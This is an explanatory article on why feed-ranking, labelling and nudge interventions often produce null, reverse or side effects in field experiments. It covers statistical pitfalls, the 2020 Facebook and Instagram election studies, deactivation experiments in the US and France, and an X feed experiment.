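# Why well-intentioned ranking and steering interventions backfire in field experiments

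## What counts as backfire, and how does a field experiment detect it?

Platforms, governments and researchers often change what people see, or how a choice is presented to them, to make them better informed, less hostile or better off. In field experiments, which are randomized experiments on people in their ordinary surroundings, many of these changes have no measurable effect and some do harm. During the 2020 US election, for example, academics working with Meta, Facebook's owner, replaced Facebook's usual ranked feed with a chronological one, which shows posts from followed accounts newest first, for a random group of consenting users. Content from untrustworthy sources, which averaged 2.6% of Facebook feeds, rose by 68.8%, according to the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023). *How do social media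 feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) found no significant change in polarization, political knowledge or other key attitudes over the three-month experiment.

An intervention here is a deliberate change to a feed, a choice, a message or an AI model, intended to improve an outcome. Ranking a feed means choosing which posts a person sees and in what order. Large platforms mostly use engagement-based ranking, which places posts higher when the software predicts they will draw clicks, likes, comments, shares or viewing time. A nudge changes how a choice is presented without removing any option, for instance by making green electricity the default. A label adds information to a post or a product, such as a fact-checker's warning or a calorie count. An alignment intervention changes an AI model's training, instructions or internal activity to try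 to make the model behave as intended.

### Three outcomes under one name

People use the word "backfire" for three different results: a null result, in which researchers detected no effect; a reverse effect, in which the target outcome changed in the opposite direction to the one intended; and a side effect, in which an outcome that the intervention was not aimed at changed. Only the reverse effect is a backfire in the strict sense. According to *Searching for the Backfire Effect* (Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer, 2020), a correction of a false claim backfires only if people end up believing the claim more than they did before the correction, or more than comparable people who never saw one. A correction that helps less than hoped, or whose benefit fades after a week, has not backfired.

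*Learning from Behavioural Changes That Fail* (Osman, McLachlan and colleagues, 2020) collects 65 studies, with examples of each outcome. Calorie information did not change people's intake (a null result). Advertisements against sugary drinks raised consumption of them in the laboratory and in the field (a reverse effect). After one environmental campaign, residents used less water but more electricity (a side effect that reduces the gain). The collection is good evidence that all these outcomes happen, but it cannot show how often, because the researchers found the studies by searching for words such as "backfire" and "rebound". A quarter of the studies also lacked a control or baseline condition, which is needed to establish a reverse effect in the strict sense.

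Looser usage is still common. *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations* is a study of short videos that teach viewers to spot manipulation. It uses "backfire" for both viewers' lower confidence in their own judgement and their greater willingness to share some manipulative posts. The lower confidence is a side effect, while the greater willingness to share is more serious and much closer to a reverse effect.

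How to classify a result depends on what the designers were trying to achieve. If they hoped a chronological feed would calm political hostility, the Facebook experiment gave a null result, with the rise in untrustworthy content and a 43% fall in uncivil content as side effects. But that rise would be a reverse effect if they had hoped to clear misinformation out of the feed. Researchers therefore need to state their goal before they see the data. Otherwise they can choose the more flattering description afterwards.

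### Where the chain breaks

Interventions like these can fail at any of three steps. The intervention has to alter what people are exposed to, that exposure has to change how they behave, and the new behavior has to change their beliefs or welfare.

An intervention often fails early because the dose, meaning how much it changed what people saw or did, is too small. The dose can be far smaller than the designers imagine. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), a guide to running such experiments, cites a finding that 1% of Twitter users consumed 80% of the fake news on the platform during the 2016 election. A perfect filter for fake news would therefore have changed little in almost everyone else's feed. The guide describes a method that needs no cooperation from the platform, in which participants install a browser extension that intercepts posts, rescores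 them and displays them in a new order. But the extension does not reach phone apps, where people do most of their scrolling.

Exposure can change while behaviour stays the same or reverts. Osman and colleagues describe office workers who accepted a small cut in the default temperature of their thermostats but overrode a larger one, which wiped out the saving. Behaviour can also change without a change in welfare. Shoppers given nutritional information chose healthier food in a simulated supermarket, but their body mass index showed no long-term change. Sometimes an intervention fails because something else it depends on is missing. Croatia made organ donation the default in the 1980s, but donation rates barely moved for several years because hospitals lacked the infrastructure to carry out more transplants.

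The Facebook experiment found that the chronological feed changed what people saw a great deal and reduced their time on the platform, but it found no change in their attitudes. If the researchers had measured only the drop in uncivil posts, the chronological feed would have looked like a success.

### What random assignment compares

People who choose a chronological feed differ from people who don't. In *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) found that users of X, formerly Twitter, who chose the chronological feed were older, used the site more often and were more likely to have a college education (63% against 56%). Any difference in their politics might come from those traits rather than the feed. The researchers therefore randomly assigned US users to either the ranked or the chronological feed in the summer of 2023 and paid them to use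 it for about seven weeks. The final survey was completed by 4,965 people. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything except the treatment, including traits nobody measured.

The protection weakens when people leave the experiment. Those who had to switch feeds dropped out slightly more often than those who could keep theirs (22.7% against 20.9%), so the team had to check that dropout could not explain the results.

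Nor does everyone do as they are told. The intention-to-treat effect is the average difference between the groups as assigned, whether or not people complied. The complier effect is the effect on people who use the treatment because of their assignment. Provided that assignment affects people only through the treatment itself, there is a simple relation between the two:

complier effect = intention-to-treat effect ÷ difference between the groups in the share actually treated

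If 60% of the treatment group and 10% of the control group use a new feed, the difference in use is 50 percentage points, so an effect of 0.06 on compliers shrinks to 0.03 in a comparison of the whole groups. A platform deciding whether to launch a feature needs this smaller, intention-to-treat estimate, because some of its users will ignore the feature too. The complier effect measures what the feed does to people who actually read it. In the X experiment, about 85% of participants said they had stuck to their assigned feed always or most of the time, and the two estimates were close.

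Randomization leaves two further problems. The first is that every estimate is a difference from a control group, and what the control group sees can change during the experiment. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to its ranked feed while the Facebook experiment was running, so the chronological feed was compared with an unusual version of the ranked one. The second is interference, where one person's treatment changes another person's outcome. If a calmer feed makes someone post more calmly, friends in the control group benefit too, and comparing individuals misses that benefit. Changing the feeds of whole groups of users together could reveal it, but Piccardi and colleagues acknowledge that browser-extension experiments cannot do this.

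### How small an effect can an experiment see?

Many of these experiments target affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other one. Researchers usually measure it with a "feeling thermometer", on which respondents rate each party from 0 to 100. Someone who gives their own party 80 and the other 20 has a gap of 60 degrees. To compare outcomes measured on different scales, researchers express effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much an outcome varies across people.

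Effects in this field are small fractions of an SD, but they can still matter. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) reranked people's feeds on three platforms and lowered an index of affective polarization by 0.027 SD. The thermometer gap narrowed by about 1.5 degrees, roughly as much as it has widened in the United States over two and a half years of rising polarization.

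Would an ordinary large experiment notice something of that size? Suppose researchers put 5,000 people in each of two groups and measure an outcome with an SD of 1. The standard error of the difference between the group averages, which is the typical size of the error that chance alone introduces, is

√(1/5,000 + 1/5,000) = 0.02

With a standard error of 0.02, the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.04 (1.96 standard errors) on either side of the estimate. If researchers repeated the experiment many times and calculated this interval each time, 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. A result is conventionally called statistically significant when the interval excludes zero, which here requires an estimate more than about 0.04 from zero. If the true effect is 0.03, only about a third of estimates will be significant, so the team would report no significant effect about two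 times out of three even though the intervention works. To detect the effect four times out of five, they would need about 17,400 people per group.

An experiment's statistical power is the probability that it will detect an effect that exists. EGAP's *Module 7 Statistical Power and Design Diagnosands*, a general teaching text, points out that after an underpowered study nobody can tell whether there was no effect or the study missed one.

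The width of the confidence interval separates an informative null result from an uninformative one, and the X experiment contains both. Among users the team moved off the ranked feed, engagement fell by 0.06 SD, with an interval running from a fall of 0.12 to a rise of 0.01. That fall is not statistically significant, but it is hardly evidence of no effect. Among users moved onto the ranked feed, the estimate for partisanship and affective polarization together was −0.004 SD, with a p-value of 0.82 (the chance of an estimate at least that far from zero if the true effect were zero). These figures imply an interval of only about 0.035 SD on either side of the estimate, so this null result is precise enough to rule out all but small effects. An effect as large as the one Stray and colleagues found would still fit inside the interval.

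The estimate is that precise because the researchers had asked the same questions before the experiment began, and party loyalties barely change in seven weeks. Adjusting for people's earlier answers therefore removed most of the noise. Only about 1,200 of the participants had started on the chronological feed, so comparing the two groups without this adjustment would give an interval of about 0.11 SD either side.

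### How chance produces a false backfire

When an intervention has no effect, a test at the 5% level will still come out significant one time in twenty. Across k independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95^k. UCLA OARC, a research computing office, calls this growth in the error rate alpha inflation.

| Independent tests, no true effects | Chance of at least one false positive | Chance of at least one false "harm" |
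|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 40% | 22% |
| 50 | 92% | 72% |

The last column follows because half of all flukes point in the harmful direction. An experiment can easily reach fifty tests by measuring ten outcomes for each of five versions of a feed. The percentages are lower when outcomes rise and fall together, but still above 5%.

The main defence is preregistration, in which researchers publish the outcomes they will measure and the analyses they will run before they have the data. This lets a reader count the tests, though it does not prevent flukes. Stray and colleagues preregistered ten outcomes and a plan to pool all five of their ranking methods into one treatment group. Three of the ten outcomes came out significant. If all ten true effects were zero and the tests were independent, three or more would come out significant only about 1% of the time. Gauthier and colleagues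 instead combined all their questions on policy and current events into one index, so that they could rely on a single test.

Analyzing subgroups adds still more tests, and the evidence for strict backfire in them is inconsistent. According to Swire-Thompson and colleagues, the reverse effects that researchers attributed to people defending their worldview appeared almost exclusively in subgroups, which differed from study to study. Reverse effects were also more common where measurement was weaker, appearing in 37% of results based on a single survey question and 8% of those based on several.

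One reason is regression to the mean. Someone who scores very low on a noisy question probably did so partly by chance, and will tend to score nearer the average next time. If answers on two occasions correlate at 0.40, people who start 2 SD below the average will on average be only 0.8 SD below it the second time, a rise of 1.2 SD without any treatment. Suppose a correction lowers everyone's belief in a false claim by 1 SD. People who started 2 SD below the average will still seem to believe the claim 0.2 SD more than before, and a hasty analyst will conclude that the correction backfired on them. With a correlation of 0.85, the spurious rise is only 0.3 SD, so their measured belief falls by 0.7 SD. A control group that answers the same question twice without the correction shows the same drift, and subtracting that drift isolates the correction's effect.

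## What happened when Facebook and Instagram changed feeds during the 2020 election?

The chronological-feed experiment was part of a larger project, the US 2020 Facebook and Instagram Election Study. Its researchers also removed reshared posts from people's feeds, showed fewer posts from politically like-minded sources, filtered out sources that repeatedly published falsehoods, removed political advertisements and paid people to leave the platforms. Each change tested a popular theory of how social media damages politics. None reduced polarization by a statistically significant amount, but several had side effects, and two of the changes left people knowing less about the news.

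### Who ran the project and who took part

Researchers inside Meta started the project by approaching two academics, Talia Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University, who brought in 15 more. The academics proposed the questions and designs. Meta could reject a design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, according to the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports that the lead academic authors had the final say over the analysis plan and the text, and worked with Meta staff on the analysis code. They preregistered their analyses and took no payment from Meta, which could not block any result. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that Michael Wagner, the professor who independently evaluated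 the collaboration, called the studies rigorous but thought Meta's hold on the agenda had reduced the academics' independence.

From 31 August to 12 September 2020, Meta recruited participants for the feed experiments by placing survey invitations at the top of people's feeds. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026) report in *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram* that, of 14.6 million Facebook users who received an invitation, about 194,000 (1.3%) consented and about 75,000 completed the first survey. On Instagram, 4.6 million invitations led to about 48,000 completed surveys. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to a control group or to one of several altered feeds. Most of the altered feeds ran from 24 September to 23 December, which covered the election and the dispute over its result. Participants knew that their feeds might change but not how.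 The researchers had also adopted a stopping rule from clinical trials that would have ended an experiment early if participants' welfare had changed far more than expected.

The people who accepted the invitation were not typical users. The control group spent 73% more time on the platforms each day than the average American monthly user, and 54% of the people in the like-minded-sources experiment were Democrats or leaned that way. The researchers weighted their estimates of attitudes to match Facebook's users as a whole. The feed experiments also shared a control group, so their results are not independent. If that group happened to become slightly less polarized than it should have, every altered feed would look slightly worse.

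### A chronological feed, and a feed without reshares

About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part in the chronological-feed experiment, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023). The researchers had predicted that showing the newest posts first would reduce polarization, but that people would also know less about the campaign and take less part in politics. Guess and colleagues detected no effect on polarization or knowledge, and Iyer reports no difference in turnout.

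With the chronological feed, untrustworthy content on Facebook rose by 68.8% and incivility fell sharply. Political content rose by 15.2%, from an average of 13.5% of the feed, and people saw more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. Untrustworthy content rose because the researchers had switched off Meta's usual ranking, which, as Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views* points out, demotes sources that repeatedly share misinformation.

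The same change had weaker effects on Instagram. Untrustworthy content rose by 22.1%, from a base of only 1.3% of the feed, and political content rose by 4.8%. Uncivil content did not fall, so the most attractive result on Facebook, a calmer feed, did not carry over to Instagram.

Percentages of a feed can also mislead when people scroll less. The control group spent 73% more time on the platforms than the average user, while the chronological group spent 37% more, or about 21% less than the control group. If the number of posts people saw fell in the same proportion, the number of untrustworthy posts they saw on Facebook rose by about a third (1.688 × 0.79 ≈ 1.34), even though the share of such posts rose by about two-thirds. The number of political posts would have fallen by about 9%. Some of the time went to competitors. Iyer reports 36% more time on TikTok and 20% more on YouTube. The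 researchers couldn't control what people watched there.

In a companion experiment, the same lead researchers removed every reshared post from the feeds of a random subset of about 23,000 Facebook users for three months. Posts go viral through resharing, and the theory was that viral posts tend to be inflammatory or false. The effect on the feed was again large. Political news fell by more than half and untrustworthy content by 30.6%. People clicked on fewer partisan news stories, and they spent only about 5% less time on the platform. But according to Platformer, their feeds became more uncivil, whereas the chronological feed had reduced incivility.

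Removing reshares did not significantly change polarization, and it reduced people's knowledge of the news. According to Princeton SPIA, Guess explains that reshares carry more material from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones, so removing them all cut out some misinformation and a larger amount of ordinary news. Iyer reports that the researchers had hypothesized that removing reshares would, on balance, reduce accurate knowledge about the campaign, though they hoped it might also reduce polarization. The drop in news knowledge is clear among the participants but less certain for Facebook users in general, because it is not statistically significant when the results are weighted to represent them.

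### Fewer posts from the user's own side

Nyhan and colleagues tested the echo-chamber theory, which holds that people become more extreme because they mostly hear from people who agree with them. They first measured how common echo chambers were among the 231 million American adults who used Facebook each month. Meta's software gives each user a score from 0 (left-leaning) to 1 (right-leaning), and a Page or group gets the average score of its audience. Sources at 0.4 or below counted as liberal, and those at 0.6 or above as conservative. The median user got 50.4% of what they saw from like-minded sources and 14.7% from sources on the other side. Only 20.6% of users got more than three-quarters of their content from their own side. Political content made up 6.9% of the median user's feed.

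The experiment covered 23,377 Facebook users. For half of them, Facebook demoted all content from like-minded friends, Pages and groups, including nonpolitical posts. The researchers used the strongest demotion that would not leave some people's feeds nearly empty. Like-minded content fell to 36.2% of what the treatment group saw, compared with 53.7% in the control group. The average person in the treatment group went from 143 like-minded posts a day to 92.

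Less than half of the space freed by showing fewer posts from like-minded sources went to opposing sources. Their share rose from 20.7% to 27.9%, while the share from sources with no clear leaning rose from 25.6% to 35.9%. A ranking system can only choose among the posts available to it, and most people follow few accounts from the other party. The treatment also had some welcome side effects, but they were tiny in absolute terms. People saw about 1.2 fewer uncivil posts a day and 0.6 fewer posts from sources that repeatedly shared misinformation.

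People also became more likely to react to the like-minded posts they still saw. The probability of a like, click or similar light response rose by 0.04 SD, and the probability of a comment or reshare rose by 0.13 SD. They became slightly less likely to engage with any given post from the other side. Nyhan and colleagues conclude that changes to an algorithm cannot fully counteract people's tendency to seek out information that fits their views.

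That may be right, but selection could produce the same pattern without any change in how people behave. Only the posts that Facebook's software had scored highest would still appear after a heavy demotion, and those are the posts people are most likely to engage with anyway. To fill the gaps, the software had to use lower-ranked, less interesting posts from other sources. Total engagement with like-minded sources still fell, by 0.24 SD for light responses and 0.12 SD for comments and reshares, because the higher engagement rate did not make up for the smaller number of posts.

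None of the eight preregistered measures of attitudes, which included affective polarization, ideological extremity and belief in false claims about the election, changed significantly. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 SD of zero. The exception was how closely people's votes and views of the candidates matched their ideology. This rose by 0.056 SD, the opposite of what an attempt to weaken echo chambers would aim for, but the estimate was less precise than the others and was not significant after correction for multiple tests. The researchers also ran 272 preregistered subgroup tests, of which about 14 would be significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold. None was significant after correction, so the experiment found no evidence that cutting like-minded content backfires on strong partisans or heavy users.

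The treatment removed about 51 like-minded posts a day, but only some of them were political. If the share was 13.5%, the average across participants' feeds, people lost about seven political posts a day from their own side. They still had television, other websites and their friends. The researchers targeted all like-minded content because they thought non-political posts, such as a fellow Republican's holiday photograph, might also strengthen someone's party identity. Their result is evidence against that idea too.

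### Removing untrustworthy sources and political advertisements

In July 2026, the project published its most direct test of the theory that misinformation in the feed misleads voters. For *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026) reduced people's exposure to untrustworthy sources by about 70% on both platforms over several months. The untrustworthy sources were Pages, groups, accounts and websites that Meta's outside fact-checkers had repeatedly caught posting falsehoods (UTS, *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare*, 2026). The researchers found no measurable effect on any of the many outcomes they had preregistered.

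Untrustworthy sources supplied 1.1% of the median Facebook user's feed, so for most people there was little to remove. Someone who sees 267 posts a day, the average in the control group of the like-minded-sources experiment, would see about three posts from these sources, and a 70% cut would remove two of them. A small minority of users saw far more, so the same percentage cut changed their feeds substantially. But Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues found no measurable effect among participants with high exposure either, which is harder to explain by how few posts were removed. One possibility is that people who see a lot of this material already believe its claims and have chosen to follow its sources, so a few months with less of it changes little.

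Another experiment tested political ads, which Twitter had banned before the 2020 election because its chief executive saw them as a risk to politics. More than half of Americans told pollsters that social media companies should not allow them at all. Allcott and colleagues removed all political ads from one group's feeds and filled the slots with other ads. For a second group, on Facebook only, they removed just the ads that campaigns had targeted using their own data, such as lists of supporters. The experiment included 36,906 people on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram. The researchers had planned to continue into December, but Meta unexpectedly stopped serving political ads when the election arrived, so the comparison covers 24 September to 3 November.

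The average Facebook user in the control group saw 23 political ads a week, and the top 1% saw at least 175. Removing these ads had no significant effect on knowledge, polarization, belief in the fairness of the election, political participation, turnout or votes. This is partly because campaigns showed the ads mostly to their own supporters, and more presidential ads asked for donations (46%) than tried to persuade (26%). Undecided voters saw fewer political ads than people who had made up their minds.

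The experiment's finding that removing only the targeted ads raised the vote for Trump (p = 0.0069) was probably a fluke. The researchers tested nine main outcomes across three treatments, and the result was no longer significant after they corrected for the number of tests. Among 27 independent tests with no true effects, two or more would come out significant about 39% of the time, and two did here. The result also made little sense, because removing all political ads, including targeted ones, did not have the same effect, and the apparent change came from people who would have seen few ads anyway.

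### Paying people to leave

The deactivation experiment was the most drastic of the six. In *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform. They paid 27% of participants $150 to deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before the election. The rest received $25 to deactivate for one week, so that both groups had agreed to the same kind of task. The experiment therefore compares people who stayed away for five more weeks with people who could return after the first.

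Most participants did as they had agreed. On a typical day in those five weeks, 15–20% of the long-deactivation group used the platform, compared with close to 90% of the control group. The researchers report complier effects for giving up the platform entirely.

People who gave up Facebook spent little of the freed time on news. The control group used the Facebook app for about 43 minutes a day. Those who gave it up spent about 8 more minutes a day on other social media, 2 more on Instagram and 1 more on news apps. They also reported getting less political information from television and news websites than before, perhaps because they had seen much of those outlets' content through Facebook.

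Their knowledge of recent news fell by 0.098 SD, nearly a fifth of the gap between participants with and without a college degree. They were less likely to know, for instance, that undercover agents had foiled a militia's plot to kidnap the governor of Michigan. They also became slightly better at telling true statements from circulating misinformation, by 0.042 SD, and fewer believed that the election had involved millions of fraudulent ballots. This improvement was not significant after correction for multiple tests. The overall knowledge index, which combined these measures with a test of candidates' policies, fell by a non-significant 0.033 SD, obscuring both the loss of news knowledge and the possible gain in recognizing misinformation.

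Political participation fell by 0.167 SD among people who left Facebook and by 0.090 SD among those who left Instagram. Most of the drop came from people posting less about politics and signing fewer petitions online, which are both hard to do without an account. Turnout did not change, and the researchers could rule out effects larger than about 1.6 percentage points in either direction. Allcott, Gentzkow and Wittenbrink (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, found that an index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved slightly, by 0.060 SD for people who left Facebook and 0.041 SD for those who left Instagram.

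### The French replication

Results from one American election might not hold elsewhere. Arceneaux, Foucault and colleagues ran a similar experiment during the French presidential election of April 2022 (*Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, 2024). They recruited 2,246 Facebook users who were willing to give up the site for several weeks for €80 and randomly chose 1,117 of them to do so.

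| Outcome of leaving Facebook | United States, 2020 | France, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Well-being or mood | +0.060 SD | +0.05 SD |
| Knowledge of the news | −0.098 SD | −0.07 SD (political news only) |
| Affective polarization | −0.031 SD, not significant | Close to zero, not significant |

The two sets of results are similar, but they measure slightly different things. The French figures are intention-to-treat effects, and compliance may have been poor. Only a little over a third of the treatment group said they had not looked at their Facebook feed at all. The survey company was checking that accounts stayed deactivated, so the researchers suspect that many people misread the question. If the answers were accurate, the effect on those who really left could be up to nearly three times as large as the French figures. The French study was also much smaller. Its designers calculated that it had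 an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.14 SD, so its estimate of 0.05 SD for well-being would be weak evidence by itself, but it is more credible because it agrees with the larger American experiment.

Arceneaux and colleagues added a second intervention to see whether advice could prevent the loss of knowledge. Between the two rounds of the election, about half of the people who left Facebook received four messages about social media addiction, privacy, misinformation and civility. Survey experiments had suggested that short messages like these work. Halfway through, this group knew more about political news than the control group, but by the end they too knew less than people who had stayed on Facebook. They were no happier than those who left without advice, and in the final survey they reported more anxiety and boredom.

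The researchers pooled the French results with earlier deactivation experiments and estimate that leaving Facebook raises well-being by 0.05 SD and lowers political knowledge by 0.09 SD. For polarization, the pooled estimate is centred on zero, but the individual studies disagree. In an American experiment in 2018, people who left became less polarized over policy issues. In Bosnia and Herzegovina in 2019, people who left Facebook during the week commemorating the Srebrenica genocide became more hostile towards other ethnic groups, which is a reverse effect in the strict sense. One explanation suggested in the Bosnian study is that people who stayed on Facebook may have seen expressions of contrition from the other side, while those who left talked mostly to members of their own group.

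### How much do the null results rule out?

Allcott and colleagues cite an estimate that affective polarization in the United States has grown by 0.021 standard deviations a year since 1978, which is a useful comparison for these null results.

| Experiment | Participants | Change in what people saw | Effect on attitudes | Unwelcome or unexpected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed | About 23,000 on Facebook, 21,000 on Instagram | Political content up 15.2%, uncivil content down 43% (Facebook) | No significant change | Untrustworthy content up 68.8% (Facebook) |
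| Reshares removed | About 23,000 on Facebook | Political news down by more than half | No significant change | Less knowledge of the news |
| Like-minded sources reduced | 23,377 on Facebook | Down from 53.7% to 36.2% of content | Rules out 0.12 SD or more | Higher rate of engagement with what remained |
| Untrustworthy sources reduced | Users of both platforms | Down by about 70% | No measurable effect | None reported |
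| Political ads removed | 36,906 on Facebook, 25,925 on Instagram | Down from 23 a week to none (Facebook) | Rules out more than 0.043 SD | None significant |
| Accounts deactivated | 19,857 on Facebook, 15,585 on Instagram | Days of use down by about 83% | Rules out more than 0.04 SD for issue polarization | Less knowledge of the news, less political participation |

Nyhan and colleagues describe their null results as precise. They can rule out effects of 0.12 SD or more on all eight attitudes, but by this yardstick 0.12 SD is nearly six years' growth in polarization. The noisiest outcome, on votes and candidates, sets that bound. For the other seven the bound is 0.1 SD, still almost five years' growth. The chronological-feed and reshares experiments had about as many Facebook participants and used similar surveys, so their precision is probably similar. All three experiments make it very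 unlikely that the feed changes had a dramatic effect within three months, but they don't rule out effects that would matter a good deal if they reached everyone on the platform.

The advertising experiment was more precise, ruling out changes of more than 0.043 SD in polarization, or about two years' growth. An effect too small to matter for the health of democracy could still make the ads a bargain for a campaign, because they cost only about $25 per thousand views. Allcott and colleagues could not rule out that $1,000 of presidential advertising produced as many as 30 net votes, compared with a published estimate of about six for television.

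The deactivation experiment came closest to finding an effect on polarization. Affective polarization fell by 0.031 SD among people who deactivated Facebook (interval from a fall of 0.062 to almost exactly zero) and by 0.030 SD among those who deactivated Instagram (interval from a fall of 0.064 to a rise of 0.003). Allcott and colleagues count both as null results because neither was significant after they corrected for the number of outcomes.

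But two separate experiments produced nearly the same estimate. If their samples are independent, combining them gives a fall of about 0.03 SD, with an interval from roughly 0.01 to 0.05. This is a rough calculation made after the fact, on one outcome out of eight, so it is weak evidence that leaving social media reduces hostility between the parties. But the results don't strongly support the absence of an effect either, since a fall of 0.03 SD would undo about a year and a half of rising polarization. Any such fall came from giving up the platform almost entirely for five weeks.

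## Do those null results show that feed algorithms do not matter?

Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said the first four papers added to evidence that the key features of its platforms do not, on their own, cause harmful polarization. *Science*, which had published three of the papers, objected to this interpretation, as did Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer. In an interview, *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (Hendrix, 2023), Wagner says that nobody serious had blamed social media alone, since American polarization rose and fell for two centuries before social media existed. It is harder to tell whether ranking has any political effect at all, and the null results leave that question more open than Clegg's statement suggested.

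### The comparison feed changed during the experiment

While the chronological-feed experiment was running, Meta made its 63 emergency "break-glass" changes, partly to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Bagchi and colleagues estimated the effect of these changes from a separate Meta dataset, which records how often Facebook users saw links to more than a thousand news outlets. Between 3 November 2020 and 8 March 2021, the share of news views that went to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24%. Bagchi and colleagues argue that this could account for a considerable part of the gap that Guess and colleagues found between the two feeds.

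That gap was 40.9%, measured as how much less untrustworthy content the ranked feed contained. (It is the same gap as the 68.8% rise under the chronological feed, seen from the other side.) If the chronological feed's level is set at 100, the ranked feed's level was 59.1. Undoing a 24% cut gives

59.1 ÷ 0.76 = 77.8

so an ordinary ranked feed would have had about 22% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. Put the other way, a switch to the chronological feed would have raised untrustworthy content by about 29%, which is still an increase but less than half the published one.

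The calculation attributes the whole fall to the emergency changes, but the news also changed after the election. Bagchi and colleagues note that a surge in election misinformation could have hidden part of the changes' effect, in which case 24% is too low. The calculation also treats the changes as if they applied throughout the 91-day study, but the fall began about 40 days in. If the changes had no effect before 3 November and cut untrustworthy content by 24% afterwards, the average cut over the study was about 13%, and the ordinary ranked feed would have contained about 32% less of it than the chronological one.

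The calculation makes two further assumptions that are harder to check. First, it assumes that two different measures of misinformation change together, which they may not. Bagchi and colleagues counted links to outlets with poor ratings for factual reporting, while Guess and colleagues counted every post from sources with two or more misinformation reports. Second, it assumes that the emergency changes did not affect the chronological feed. But if fewer people saw a false story in their ranked feeds, fewer would have reshared it, and it would have appeared less often in chronological feeds.

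The timing is uncertain because Meta has never published a full list of the measures. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes 12 of them from a leaked congressional memo that Jackson helped write. One demoted posts in proportion to their estimated probability of containing hate speech or incitement, so a post rated 60% likely to contain either lost 60% of its distribution. Others demoted publishers with low quality scores and posts that mentioned voter fraud. Meta lifted the voter-fraud measure on 30 November and the proportional demotions in early December, then restored both after the attack on the Capitol on 6 January. Some measures were therefore off for the last weeks of the experiment and back on after it ended, but the 24% estimate averages over the whole period.

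Jackson reports that Guess and colleagues stand by their process and results and say they had warned that the findings were more nuanced than Meta suggested. Their paper had acknowledged that a different ranking system might have given different results. That caveat is fair, but it didn't tell readers that the control group's ranking system had changed partway through. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, a critique of industry control over such collaborations, objects that none of the project's original publications explicitly mentioned the emergency changes. The academics may not have known much about them. *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2024), a later paper from the same project, discloses that the academic authors asked Meta for more details and did not receive them.

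The objection weakens the finding about exposure more than the null result on attitudes. Meta's cleanup of the ranked feed widened the difference in untrustworthy content between the two groups, which made any harm from that content easier to detect. The bias probably runs the other way for incivility. Meta was demoting hate speech in the control group's ranked feed, so switching to the chronological feed may have reduced incivility less than it usually would, making any calming effect on users harder to detect.

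The critics' evidence also implies that ranking strongly influences what people see. González-Bailón and colleagues traced about a billion posts that American adults reshared between July 2020 and February 2021, and found that the spread of misinformation dropped dramatically when Meta moderated most aggressively. The study had no control group, so it shows only that the two coincided. The paper also cites an earlier analysis by Bandy and Diakopoulos, which found only minimal effects from a measure that promoted credible news sources. Still, the randomized experiments had already shown large changes in exposure, so the dispute is over how large the effect was in ordinary times.

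### Switching an algorithm on

The Facebook experiment took the ranked feed away from people who had been using it, often for years. If the algorithm had already shaped their opinions, removing it for three months might not undo that. Gauthier and colleagues could test both adding and removing the ranked feed on X because some users already had it and others used the chronological feed. Of the 4,965 people in the seven-week experiment, 3,759 had been using the ranked feed and 1,206 the chronological one. Random assignment moved 580 of the 1,206 to the ranked feed and kept the other 626 on the chronological feed.

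The table gives intention-to-treat effects in standard deviations. Positive numbers on the first four rows mean more conservative or more pro-Kremlin opinions.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| All opinions on policy and current events | +0.124 (p = 0.004) | +0.017 (p = 0.453) |
| Policy priorities | +0.111 (p = 0.016) | +0.035 (p = 0.150) |
| Investigations of Trump are unacceptable | +0.083 (p = 0.026) | 0.000 (p = 0.992) |
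| War in Ukraine | +0.123 (p = 0.007) | +0.007 (p = 0.773) |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | −0.004 (p = 0.824) | +0.002 (p = 0.883) |
| Engagement with X | +0.140 (p = 0.014) | −0.055 (p = 0.081) |

25.2% of the people moved onto the ranked feed thought the criminal investigations of Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The people who were moved were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. These are sizeable differences after seven weeks on a different feed.

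Neither switch in the X experiment changed affective polarization, which matches the Meta results. Opinions on current events did change, and many people hold those less firmly than their party loyalties. A study that measured only feelings about parties would have missed this effect.

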